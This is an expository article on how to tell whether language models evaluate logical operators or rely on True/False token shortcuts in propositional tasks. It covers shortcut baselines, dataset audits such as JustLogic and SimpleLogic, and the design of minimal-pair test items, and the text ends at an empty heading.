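# Telling logical reasoning from True/False token shortcuts in language models

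## What a propositional task asks, and two ways to get it right

Propositional logic deals with whole statements, each of them true or false, and with the words that join or modify them, such as "and", "or" and "not". A propositional task is a question whose answer follows from truth values combined by such words. The prompt "True and False is" is about the smallest example, and its correct continuation is "False". Benchmarks for language models, which are programs that predict the next piece of a text, have included questions like this for years. Researchers like them because a few lines of code can check every answer and vary every part of the question. However, a model may write "False" here because it applied "and" to the two values, or because it repeated the last truth value in the prompt.

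### Operators and truth tables

An operator takes one or more truth values, its operands, and returns a truth value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* defines an operator as truth-functional if the result always depends entirely on the truth or falsity of the parts. "Necessarily" is not truth-functional, since it makes a true statement out of some truths and a false one out of others. The operators in propositional tasks are truth-functional, so a truth table with one row per combination of inputs fully defines each of them.

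| A | B | A and B | A or B | A xor B | A implies B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | False | True |
| True | False | False | True | True | False |
| False | True | False | True | True | True |
| False | False | False | False | False | True |

"Not" takes one operand and reverses it. "Or" is inclusive, so it is true when either or both sides are true. "Xor" is exclusive, so it is true when exactly one side is true. Evaluating a nested expression starts with the innermost brackets and works outward. For example, suppose P is true and Q and R are false in "(P and Q) implies not R". Then "P and Q" is False and "not R" is True, so the whole expression becomes "False implies True", which is True.

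The last column shows the material conditional, which is false only when A is true and B is false. Benchmarks call it "implies", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* (2023) treats that name as a plain error. Whether one statement implies another depends on what would hold in other circumstances, which can't be determined from their two truth values.

The same entry lists all sixteen truth functions of two operands and labels six of them "impostors" because they ignore at least one input. One always returns True, and another returns its second operand unchanged. A model that always copies the second truth word (an explicit True or False) is therefore computing a truth function, but not the one in the prompt.

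### Three formats

The simplest format is the literal expression, in which the operands are the truth words. BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks from 2022, made it popular. Its Boolean Expressions task uses random expressions built from True, False, "and", "or" and "not", according to the official description reproduced in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) generated thousands more, each with three to six truth words and brackets nested at most three deep. A typical item reads "((not False) and False) or (False and True) is", and the answer is False. CodeLlama-13B, a mid-sized model for programming, got 82% right from instructions alone and 89.25% with three solved examples in the prompt.

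A second format separates the facts from the rules. One problem in *A Implies B* (2024) has the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", the facts that A is true, B is false and D is true, and a question about C. The model has to find the relevant rule and facts before combining them. The use of "implies" also differs, because the prompt gives the conditional as true and the solver works back to the value of C. Only one row of the truth table has both the conditional and "A or B" true, and C is true in that row. If "A or B" were false, two rows would remain and C would be undetermined, so the task allows that as a third answer. Mistral and Gemma models of 7 to 27 billion parameters wrote the correct proof and value on 70% to 86% of these problems.

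Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoid the third answer by defining the queried letter as a logical expression, so it always has a definite value. In the prompt "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", the answer is True.

In the third format, the model labels a claim based on premises written in ordinary sentences. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this example: either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark; if relics are artifacts, fertilizers contain phosphorus; if dogs can bark, fertilizers contain phosphorus. The claim that fertilizers contain phosphorus is then true. If the premises neither support nor contradict the claim, the right label is "uncertain". Such a text has fewer truth words to copy, but the model can still use what it already knows about the world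 instead of reasoning from the premises. On LogiQA 2.0, an older benchmark, models scored 52.1% without seeing the premises, compared with 25% for guessing. JustLogic draws its sentences at random so that world knowledge is little help. GPT-5.5 scored 88.8% on it, and a small group of human participants averaged 73.0%.

### From prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "True", "true" and "True" with a space in front are usually different tokens, a nuisance for anyone comparing answers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the route from prompt to prediction. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. In each layer an attention block moves information between positions,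 a feedforward block transforms each position separately, and both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the total at the final position into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here z_w is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that after "True and False is" the token "False" has a logit of 12 and "True" has a logit of 11. "False" is then e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable as "True", whatever the other logits are, so researchers often look only at the difference between these two logits, called the logit gap. To generate text, the model takes the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and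 repeats the process.

Reading the answer from the first token is convenient, but it can mislead with chat-tuned models, which may open with "Sure" or "The answer". *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with written answers on multiple-choice questions. Under one prompt, Llama2-7b-Chat's written answer differed from the option with the highest first-token probability in 51.4% of cases. Accuracy was 34.9% using first-token probabilities and 41.0% using written answers.

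A model does much better on these tasks when it writes out its reasoning before answering. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning expressions with 31 operators in five levels. It scored 59% when it had to answer immediately, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and 99.2% when it could work through the operators one by one in writing. A plausible reason is that a model has a fixed number of layers. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025) reports that the correct value emerges in later layers as the nesting gets deeper, so a deep enough expression would need more layers than the model has. Writing out the steps avoids this limit by splitting one deep expression into many shallow ones.

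A model's written reasoning need not match the computation that produced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly with a kind of internal lookup table but, when asked, described carrying digits the way children learn to. Written reasoning can also contain a logical error and still reach the right answer. A standard prompt for Boolean Expressions, still in use in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026), contains a worked example that expands "not True and True" as "not (True and True)". By the usual convention "not" applies first, which gives "(not True) and True". Both expressions evaluate to False, so checking only the answer would not reveal the error.

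A model that can write before answering also doesn't need to do the logic itself. When Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, tried to make the old task harder by lengthening the expressions, their test model used a line of Python to evaluate each one and stayed accurate. They had to replace some truth words with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". Requiring an immediate answer makes the task harder for the model but gives the investigator a cleaner test, since all the computation between the prompt and the truth word happens inside the network.

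### Operator evaluation and token shortcuts

Operator evaluation means computing the answer from both the operator and its operands, according to the truth table. A token shortcut is a rule that gets many items right from the truth words or operator words present, without combining them in that way. Under operator evaluation, unlike under a shortcut, the answer changes exactly when changing an operator or operand changes the value of the expression.

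For the prompt "True and False is", the shortcut "copy the last truth word" and operator evaluation both give False. This prompt is an agreement item for that shortcut. For "True or False is", operator evaluation gives True but the shortcut still gives False, so this prompt is a conflict item. Agreement items alone cannot distinguish the shortcut from operator evaluation, however many are used.

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) similarly defines shortcut reasoning as answering correctly when a hint is in the prompt and incorrectly when it is removed. This definition needs adjusting for propositional tasks, because the truth words that might serve as the hint also make up the question, so removing them leaves nothing to answer. Instead, one has to change the truth words or the operator and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

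"Genuine reasoning" here means only that dependence on operator and operands. Experiments can test for it without settling whether the model understands conjunction in any richer sense. A pocket calculator would meet this definition, as would the hand-built network in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026), which provably evaluates Boolean expressions of any depth by collapsing one level per pass. That result shows that this kind of network can evaluate operators, but not whether a particular trained model does.

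### The main shortcuts

Five rules account for most of the suspicion.

| Shortcut | An item it gets right | An item it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the last truth word | "True and False is" | "False and True is" |
| Copy the only truth word | "A is true. A implies B. B is" | "not True is" |
| Go with the majority | "True or True or False is" | "True and True and False is" |
| Answer from the operator word alone ("and" gives False, "or" gives True) | "True and False is" | "True and True is" |
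| Favour one label (here False) | "True and False is" | "True or False is" |

"True and False is" appears three times in the middle column. It is an obvious first choice for a test item but a poor one, because a model can answer it correctly by evaluating the operator or by using any of three shortcuts. In the fourth row, the model answers from the operator word alone. Its answer still changes when "and" becomes "or", so a test must also check that the answer depends on the operands.

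Several of these tendencies are supported by evidence, mostly from related tasks. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) showed that GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt, appeared near the end of it, or were common in the model's training text. In one case, three quarters of the solved examples were labelled Positive but the last was labelled Negative, and nearly 90% of the predictions were Negative. Because those labels belonged to solved examples rather than to operands inside a question, the result makes copying and counting plausible for propositional tasks but doesn't establish either.

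Results differ on which label models favour. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean towards "No" on yes-no questions in all the models it covered, weaker in larger and instruction-tuned ones. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found a lean towards "no", regardless of what the answer implied. But in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models leaned strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no. Anyone testing True and False should therefore measure the lean for the model and prompt they are using.

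The list of five rules is not complete. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that the small model phi-1.5 flipped its answer on chains of "not" whenever parentheses were added. Parentheses cannot change the value of such a chain, and none of the rules predicts that they would change the model's answer.

### What a score can tell

Ordinary training does not particularly favor the operator over a shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) observes that the standard objective does not distinguish logical inference from surface patterns that lead to the same answers. If the test items share the regularities of the training items, a high test score supports the prediction that the model will do well on similar items, but it is little evidence about items where those regularities break. Removing the regularities is laborious. *The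 Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a deduction dataset with strong correlations between superficial features and labels, and warns that even after rebalancing, a model might exploit subtler ones.

Chen, Yan and colleagues paired each of their problems with a twin in which one fact was reversed, which also reversed the correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 63.9% of the original problems correctly, but it got both problems right in only 38.4% of the pairs. A model that always wrote "True" would get exactly one problem right in every pair. The drop does not prove that the model used a shortcut, since a model with the same accuracy on the twins and purely random errors would get both right about 41% of the time. But 63.9% greatly overstates how often the model's answer followed the facts.

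## How much a shortcut alone can score

The first step in evaluating a model on a propositional task is to run the shortcuts themselves on the test set, which takes a few lines of code and no language model. Without this step, the only baseline for a score such as CodeLlama-13B's 82% on Boolean expressions is random guessing, which a good shortcut easily beats.

### Two truth words and one operator

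The smallest complete test set for "and" and "or" has eight items, because each of the two operators has four combinations of True and False. Four of the answers are True and four are False, so always giving the same answer scores 4 out of 8.

Copying the last truth word gives the correct answer for 6 of the 8 expressions that join two truth words with "and" or "or". It fails only on "False and True" and "True or False". Always answering False for "and" and True for "or" also scores 6, failing on "True and True" and "False or False".

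No other rule that ignores the operator can beat copying. Such a rule must give the same answer to "True and False" as to "True or False", so it gets one of them wrong. It also gets one of "False and True" and "False or True" wrong, so it can score at most 6 of 8. A model that scores 75% here may have ignored the operator completely or used only the operator.

Adding xor gives twelve items, again with equal numbers of True and False answers. Copying gets two of the four new items right, for a total of 8. Answering from the operator word also scores 8, because xor is true in half its rows. The best rule that ignores the operator now scores 9. It answers True unless both operands are False, which is the same as treating every operator as "or". This works best because all three operators return False when both operands are False, and two of the three return True for any other pair.

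| Rule | "and" (4 items) | "or" (4) | "xor" (4) | and/or total | Total with xor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the last truth word | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 12 |
| Treat every operator as "or" | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 12 |
| Answer from the operator word | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 12 |
| Always say False | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 12 |

Adding the third operator lowered the score for copying from 75% to 67%, but the highest possible score for a rule that ignores the operator stayed at 75%. Every rule listed in the table would score much lower if an operator counted as correct only when all four rows of its truth table were right.

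Longer expressions raise the scores of some shortcuts and lower those of others. Take a chain of n truth words joined by "and", with every combination included once. Only one combination is True, so a model that answers False whenever it sees "and" is right on $1 - 2^{-n}$ of the items, which is 75% for two words, 87.5% for three and 96.9% for five. Copying the last word is right on $\tfrac{1}{2} + 2^{-n}$, which falls from 75% to 62.5% and then 53.1%. Chains of "or" give the same figures, with True as the fixed answer, while on chains of xor both rules stay at 50%. A model can therefore score over 95% on "and" chains of five or more words without reading the truth words, even though such a test can look hard.

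### Questions whose form gives the answer away

Listing all the truth assignments can also show that a question can be answered without the facts it gives. "(P and Q) implies P" is True in all four rows of its truth table, so a prompt that gives the values of P and Q doesn't test whether the model uses them. "P or Q or R" is True in seven of its eight rows, so it is nearly as poor a test.

Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, applied this kind of enumeration to multiple-choice questions. Each question has four options, each option joins two short answers with AND, OR or NEITHER/NOR, and exactly one option is correct. Ignoring what the short answers meant, they tried every way of marking them true or false and kept the assignments that left exactly one option correct. If all the remaining assignments make the same option correct, the question can be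 answered from its form alone.

Suppose a question has the options "marker or chalk", "marker or crayon", "chalk or crayon" and "crayon or pencil", and only one is correct. "Marker", "chalk" and "crayon" each appear in more than one option, so none of them can be a right answer. That leaves "pencil", so the last option must be correct whatever the question is.

The form settled 4.30% of the questions in a commonsense benchmark and 5.15% in a reading-comprehension one. Nearly all of these questions (42 of 43 and 98 of 103) had options that all used OR. In the reading-comprehension benchmark, the form settled about one in five of these OR questions. It settled no questions whose options all used AND, because marking an option's own two answers true and everything else false makes that option the only correct one. The percentages also leave out questions where the form only rules out some options.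 If it narrows four options to two, guessing between them is right half the time, but the question doesn't count as settled.

### The JustLogic audit

Enumeration suits questions with a small, explicit structure, but for test sets written in ordinary sentences, an auditor has to look for rules that use only surface features of the text. Chen and colleagues did this for their own benchmark, JustLogic. Always answering "uncertain", one of its three labels, scores 35.0% on the 1,050 test items.

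The best rule first checks whether the claim's proposition appears in the paragraph of premises. If it doesn't, the rule answers "uncertain". If it does, the rule looks for stock negation phrases to decide between true and false. It never combines two premises. Using the text alone, the rule scored 71.8%. It scored 79.6% when it also had the generator's symbol table, which records the letter each sentence stands for and so shows whether two wordings express the same proposition. That is higher than seven of the ten language models tested, including GPT-4o and OpenAI o1. Only GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 did better.

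The rule works because the generator makes each true or false claim from the argument's conclusion or its negation, so the claim's content has to appear in the premises. It takes uncertain claims from outside the argument. The longest run of words shared by claim and paragraph averaged about 10 words for true and false claims and 2.5 for uncertain ones. The claim's wording also helped predict the label, because nearly all true and false claims used a phrase such as "the claim that … holds true", compared with 37.9% of uncertain ones. A rule that used only the claim's wording, without the paragraph, scored 66.4%.

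Simpler checks had missed all this. A classifier given the words in the paragraph and claim, but not their order, scored 37.0%, barely above the 35.0% for a constant answer. GPT-4, given the claims without their premises, scored 33.7%, but a basic classifier trained on the claims alone reached 63.2%. The classifier could learn the generator's patterns from its training set, whereas GPT-4 had no training set to learn them from.

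*PetriBench* (2026) tests models on Petri nets, diagrams in which counters move between places according to fixed rules. Its shortcut baseline, built from simple counts such as the size of the net, stayed within about five percentage points of trivial baselines on all six tasks. This is good evidence against shortcuts based on those counts, but little evidence about regularities that the counts don't capture. The word-count classifier on JustLogic would have been similarly reassuring.

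A model may not use a shortcut that exists in the data, so Chen and colleagues re-scored the models on two sets of items where the rule's main trick cannot help. One set contains only true and false claims, whose content all appears in the paragraph. The other contains the items that the rule gets wrong.

| | All items | True and false claims only | Items the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 85.1% | 83.2% |
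| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9% | 74.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 51.0% | 55.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 64.6% | 47.6% | 49.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 57.8% | 52.4% | 55.1% |
| Human participants | 73.0% | 67.9% | 77.8% |

Every model lost accuracy on both sets. GPT-5.5's lead over Llama3-70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points on the items the rule gets wrong. The eighteen human participants, who answered seven questions each, did better on those items, so they were probably not using the rule.

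Each model's drop may reflect a tendency to answer "uncertain" rather than reliance on the shortcut. More than four fifths of the items the rule gets wrong are true or false claims, and all the models did best on uncertain ones. GPT-4o-mini answered "uncertain" on 67.7% of all items, about twice as often as it should have. A model that says "uncertain" whenever it fails to find a proof would lose points on this subset without ever comparing the claim's words with the paragraph's. The re-scoring gives a fairer ranking of the models, but it doesn't show how they reached their answers.

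Two experiments on the premises have a similar limit. Shuffling the order of the premises leaves the correct answer unchanged, and accuracy changed little, rising 2.8 points for GPT-4o-mini and falling 3.3 for Llama3-8B. Replacing the premises with a paragraph from another item makes "uncertain" the correct answer every time, so a perfect reasoner graded against the original labels would score 35.0%. GPT-4o-mini answered "uncertain" on every item and scored 34.95%, and Llama3-8B scored 36.95%.

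The swap result is evidence against the wording shortcut, which doesn't use the paragraph and would still have scored 66.4%. But the overlap rule would pass both experiments. Shuffling doesn't change which propositions appear in the paragraph. Swapping removes the claim's proposition, so the rule gives "uncertain", as a good reasoner would, and every swapped item is an agreement item for this rule.

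### SimpleLogic and the case that shortcuts are inherent

JustLogic's leaks came from one generator, which its makers could redesign. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) argues more broadly that some shortcuts are inherent to logic problems, and that nobody can remove them all. Its experiments used BERT, an early language model that reads a whole text at once and classifies it.

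Each SimpleLogic problem lists some facts, some rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and a query. The label is True if the query follows from the facts and rules, and False otherwise. A problem's depth is the number of steps needed to settle it, from 0 to 6. The researchers showed that BERT had enough capacity for these problems by setting its weights by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one step of deduction. This version solved every problem.

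They then trained BERT in the usual way on problems from two generators. Rule-Priority picks facts and rules at random, then works out the label. Label-Priority assigns truth values first, then picks facts and rules to fit them. Both generators can produce any problem in the space, and the correct way to solve a problem doesn't depend on which one produced it.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
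|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

BERT was nearly perfect on problems from the generator it had trained on, but sometimes close to chance on problems from the other generator. Training on both did not fix this. The jointly trained model scored 55.2% at depth 6 on a slightly altered version of Label-Priority.

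One shortcut BERT had learned was to use the number of rules to predict the label. In the Rule-Priority data, 92.7% of problems with 80 rules had the label True. Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version in which the number of rules no longer predicted the label (for up to 80 rules). On this version, the original BERT's accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. Training BERT on the balanced version raised its accuracy on Label-Priority problems at that depth from 57.3% to 68.1%, but it was still far from solving them.

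Their argument that such features are inherent relies on the monotonicity of deduction, which means that adding a fact or a rule can never make a provable query unprovable. A query is therefore more likely to be provable when there are more rules, so the number of rules should predict the label unless the dataset was deliberately built to prevent this. The number of facts should also predict the label, and combinations of features predict it even better.

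They also showed how quickly the amount of data needed to remove shortcuts grows. If a share p of the problems with some feature are True, balancing them by discarding surplus True problems takes about $1/(2(1-p))$ times as much data. For problems with 15 facts, p was 0.908 and the factor was 5.5. Fixing the average rule length as well raised the factor to 20, and also fixing the number of rules raised it to 55.6.

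The monotonicity argument is sound for SimpleLogic, where the task is to decide whether something is provable, but it doesn't carry over to evaluating expressions. Adding "or True" makes an expression true, adding "and False" makes it false, and negating the whole expression reverses its value, so a longer expression need not favour either label. If a test includes every expression together with its negation, a rule that ignores the operators scores exactly 50%. However, a rule that uses only the operator words would still score 75% on "and" and its negation. The argument's broader point, that removing one shortcut can leave another available, therefore still holds.

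A test designer only needs to remove the predictive features that are easy to compute. Removing every predictive feature is impossible because the text of a problem determines its label, so the result of correct reasoning will always predict it.

Weakening the correlations between superficial features and labels has turned out to take much less data than the 2022 estimates suggest, because those assumed sampling problems at random and then discarding some. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* describes editing each problem into a nearly identical one with the opposite label, for example by deleting a rule that the proof needs and adding a useless one with the same conclusion. This only doubles the data, and it weakens the correlations for many features at once. In the Rule-Priority problems, the correlation with the label fell from 0.277 to 0.019 for the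 number of rules, and from 0.431 to 0.078 for the number of times the query appears. A model might still use these shortcuts by learning to recognise the edited problems, in which the correlations are reversed.

Small models trained with these twins, and also on written proofs, transferred better to Label-Priority problems, scoring 85.1% instead of 76.9% with the same amount of training data, although results varied by several points between runs. In the simplest setup, where a model learned only to give the label, adding the twins cut its accuracy on ordinary Rule-Priority problems from 87.9% to 55.7%. Apparently the model had been relying on the shortcuts and learned little else once they were gone.

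*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) builds the same idea into its generator. The generator makes a problem unprovable by corrupting one randomly chosen axiom in a proof, and it uses fresh random strings as names. These precautions are sensible, but JustLogic's generator was also carefully designed, and its leaks became apparent only when shortcuts were run on the finished items.

Another way to avoid the shortcut is to give the model a smaller task. In *Reasoning in Transformers*, Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) reproduced the BERT failure and then trained BART, a text-generating model of similar size, on proofs. Training BART to write whole proofs didn't help much, since it scored 75.2% on Label-Priority problems after training on Rule-Priority ones. When BART only had to name the next applicable rule, and a conventional program applied it and updated the facts, accuracy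 exceeded 99.8% for every pairing of training and test data. Knowing the total number of rules does little to help a model pick the next one. But the program did part of the reasoning, so the result doesn't show that BART could evaluate a whole problem internally.

Larger models have since solved problems of this kind without special training. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (M. Roy and colleagues, 2025) extended SimpleLogic to depth 11 and added a second version that replaced adjectives with random character strings. GPT-5 scored 100% on both versions, each with 3,600 problems. Counting the rules in each problem could not produce that score, since even the strongest of these statistical features predicts some labels incorrectly. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 93% with ordinary words and 65% with random strings, so its success depended partly on the vocabulary.

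GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* reports that open models of about 30 billion parameters fell to chance on Label-Priority problems from depth 2 onward when they had to answer immediately, while one of them, Qwen 3, stayed above 90% when it could write out its steps. The 2022 result is therefore out of date as an assessment of what language models can deduce, but it is still a good reason to distrust a high score from a model that answers immediately and has been tested only on problems from one generator.

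## Building items on which shortcut and operator disagree

Random sampling may produce very few conflict items, so it is better to build them deliberately. The procedure below starts from the smallest complete set and makes one change at a time. Each change rules out particular shortcuts, but most also make the items harder in ways unrelated to logic.

### Change the operator, then the operands

Replacing "and" with "or" in "True and False is" changes the correct answer from False to True. The two prompts are a minimal pair, meaning they differ in only one element. "False and True is" and "False or True is" are another. Any rule that ignores the operator gets one prompt in each pair wrong.

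A model that gets both pairs right has used the operator word, but may have used nothing else. When one operand is true and the other false, "and" always gives False and "or" always gives True, so the rule "and means False, or means True" scores 100% on these four items. The rule fails only when the operands have the same truth value. The second step is therefore to test each operator on all four rows of its truth table. Wrong answers are in bold.

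| Item | Correct answer | Copy the last truth word | Answer from the operator word |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and True | True | True | **False** |
| True and False | False | False | False |
| False and True | False | **True** | False |
| False and False | False | False | False |
| True or True | True | True | True |
| True or False | True | **False** | True |
| False or True | True | True | True |
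| False or False | False | False | **True** |

If an operator counts as correct only when all four of its rows are right, both rules' scores fall from 75% to 0, because each rule gets at least one row of every operator wrong. A fair coin passes an operator one time in 16. A coin that lands True with probability $q$ passes "and" with probability $q(1-q)^3$, which is at most about 10.5%, so a bias towards False helps only a little. A model that treats every operator as "or" would still pass "or", so a pass on one operator means little unless the model also passes the other.

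*Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) applies the same standard to networks trained on Boolean functions. A predicted truth table counts as correct only if it matches the target on every combination of inputs.

Under this scoring, a model that evaluates the operator but errs at random on 10% of prompts gets all four rows right only 66% of the time, so a low score doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. The pattern of answers is more informative than the total. Four answers can form sixteen patterns, one for each truth function of two operands. In the order of the table, copying the second word produces "True, False, True, False", and four Falses suggest a fixed answer. If the investigator rewords the prompt several times, a shortcut should keep producing the same pattern, while random errors should fall on different rows.

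Longer expressions have too many rows to run in full, since ten truth words give 1,024 combinations. For a chain of "and", it is enough to test the version with every word True and, for each position, a version with only that word changed to False. Ten words then need eleven items, and a model must use every operand to get them all right.

Random sampling gives a much weaker test. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) drew truth values uniformly for chains of one to ten operators, with 50 problems for each operator and length. Five "and"s join six values, so the answer is False in 63 of 64 cases, and a model that always said False would have about a 45% chance of getting all 50 right. GPT-4o's perfect score there is therefore almost no evidence of reasoning. Its perfect score on chains of two "and"s is much better evidence, because always answering False would produce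 one only about once in 800 attempts.

### Balance labels, positions and counts

Only one row of "and" is True. Adding operators with the opposite proportions, such as "or", and using every row equally often balances the labels without raising the score for copying the last word. Using "True and True" three times also lowers the score for always answering False from 75% to 50%, but it raises the copying score from 75% to 83%, because copying gives the correct answer on the repeated item.

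Scoring the two labels separately also helps. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* defines a model's competence floor as the lower of its accuracies on Yes items and No items. Always giving the same answer produces a floor of 0, and random guessing produces a floor of about 0.5. Qwen3-0.6B scored 54.8% overall but had a floor of 0.095 because it answered Yes to nearly every item. However, the floor detects only fixed answers. On the eight items above, copying gets three of the four True items and three of the four False items right, so its floor is 0.75.

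Swapping the operands tests whether a model copies its answer from a fixed position. "True and False" and "False and True" are both false, but a model that copies would answer them differently. Testing whether a model picks the majority word takes at least three truth words, since a mixed pair has no majority. On "True and True and False", the majority rule gives the wrong answer, but copying the last word gives the right one. On "True and False and True", the majority rule fails, and so does copying either the first or the last word. Longer expressions may also need more computation, so comparisons should be between items of equal length.

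### Add irrelevant truth words

Adding "and True" to an expression never changes its value, and neither does adding "or False". "True and False and True" is still False, although its last word is True. Another method is to add a fact that the question doesn't use, as in "A is True, B is False, C is True. A and B is". Copying the last truth word and following the majority both give True here, but the correct answer is False. An unused fact also prevents a model from copying the only truth word, since there is no longer just one.

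The position of the facts within a problem also matters. Chen and colleagues used problems that define one letter in terms of others, and presented each problem both with the facts first and with the expressions first. They also reassigned the variable names at random so that no particular letter could serve as a cue.

When a prompt contains unused facts, the model has to find the relevant ones before it can apply the operator. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measured how much irrelevant text hurts performance on arithmetic word problems. When 60 irrelevant sentences were added to problems that already mentioned four irrelevant people, the share that DeepSeek R1 solved at least once in five attempts fell from 65% to 25%.

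Neutral additions seem to add less difficulty, at least for a model trained on them. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* reports training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on chains of 24 simple if-then rules. Inserting "and True" and "or False" into the rules raised the number of training steps needed for 90% accuracy from 20 to 25. Rules with real conjunctions, where the model had to establish both conditions, took 95 steps.

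### Replace or redefine the truth words

A model may have seen "True and False is False" in its training text, or may favor one of the words. Neutral symbols remove both problems. A prompt could say that # stands for true and @ for false, then ask for the value of "# and @". Swapping the meanings in half the prompts keeps a preference for either symbol from improving the model's score.

Replacing True and False with symbols doesn't by itself rule out copying, because a model can copy @ as easily as False. The answers also need labels that appear only in the instructions, not among the operands, for example "write X if the expression is true and Y if it is false".

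Another option is to redefine True and False, but simply swapping their meanings doesn't work. If "True" means false and "False" means true, then "True and False" means false and true, which is false and so is written "True". With all the rows worked out this way, the written table for "and" becomes the ordinary table for "or", and vice versa. Copying the last word therefore still gets six of the eight items right.

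Reversing only the answers works better. The prompt keeps the usual meanings for the operands but asks for "False" when the expression is true and "True" when it is false. The explanations now predict very different scores:

| What the model does | Score on the eight items |
|---|---|
| Evaluates the operator and follows the instruction | 100% |
| Copies the last truth word | 25% |
| Writes the opposite of the last truth word | 75% |
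| Evaluates the operator but ignores the instruction | 0% |

The last row shows that a model can do the logic correctly and still score very low. Full truth-table scoring is still necessary because a model that copies and then reverses its answer fails on both operators, as in the third row.

Unfamiliar notation can lower scores by itself. Malek and colleagues asked models to pick the negation of a formula from four options, with either single letters or random 20-character strings as names. On the deepest formulas, OpenAI o1 scored 75% with letters and 62% with strings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 80% to 62%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed at 82%. These figures are imprecise because each condition had only about 20 problems. In their written solutions, models shortened the strings to single letters and then made copying errors, which may explain the drops.

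The effect can also be much larger and go in either direction. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (2026) tests modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, with pairs of problems, and marks a pair correct only if the model gets both right. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38% when the prompt named the relevant conditions, 6% when it spelled them out in English and 44% when it gave them in a formal notation. A control question in the same notation, such as asking for the value of B alone, gives some idea of how much of a drop comes from trouble reading the notation rather than trouble with the logic.

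Negation in the question is especially risky. In the probability benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% on questions beginning "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", but 17.5% when the same questions used "not correct" or "not valid". In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that...?" is often used to seek agreement, so a Yes may reflect a reasonable reading. Putting "not" inside the expression is safer.

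### Invent an operator

Changing the operator's name removes whatever the model associates with "and" or "or". Rao and colleagues gave operators invented names and put each one's truth table in the prompt. For example, "A TARN B" is true only when both A and B are false. Another invented operator, ZENT, has the same table as xor, so comparing the two separates the effect of an unfamiliar name from that of an unfamiliar table.

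At five operators, none of the five models did significantly worse on ZENT than on xor, though 50 problems per operator were too few to detect a gap of a few points. Llama 3.1 70B scored 96% on ZENT at eight operators but averaged 66.5% on the four invented operators with less familiar tables. Its difficulty apparently came from the tables rather than the names.

The table in the prompt makes single-operator questions very easy, since the model only has to find the matching row. It also creates a new shortcut. TARN outputs False in three of its four rows, so a model that always gives the table's most common output scores 75% on these questions.

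Answer length was a further difficulty. When Rao and colleagues capped replies at 256 tokens, GPT-4o scored 98% on xor but only 44% on ZENT at five operators. It wrote longer solutions for the invented operator, and the cap cut them off. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, it scored 100%.

### Make the test fair

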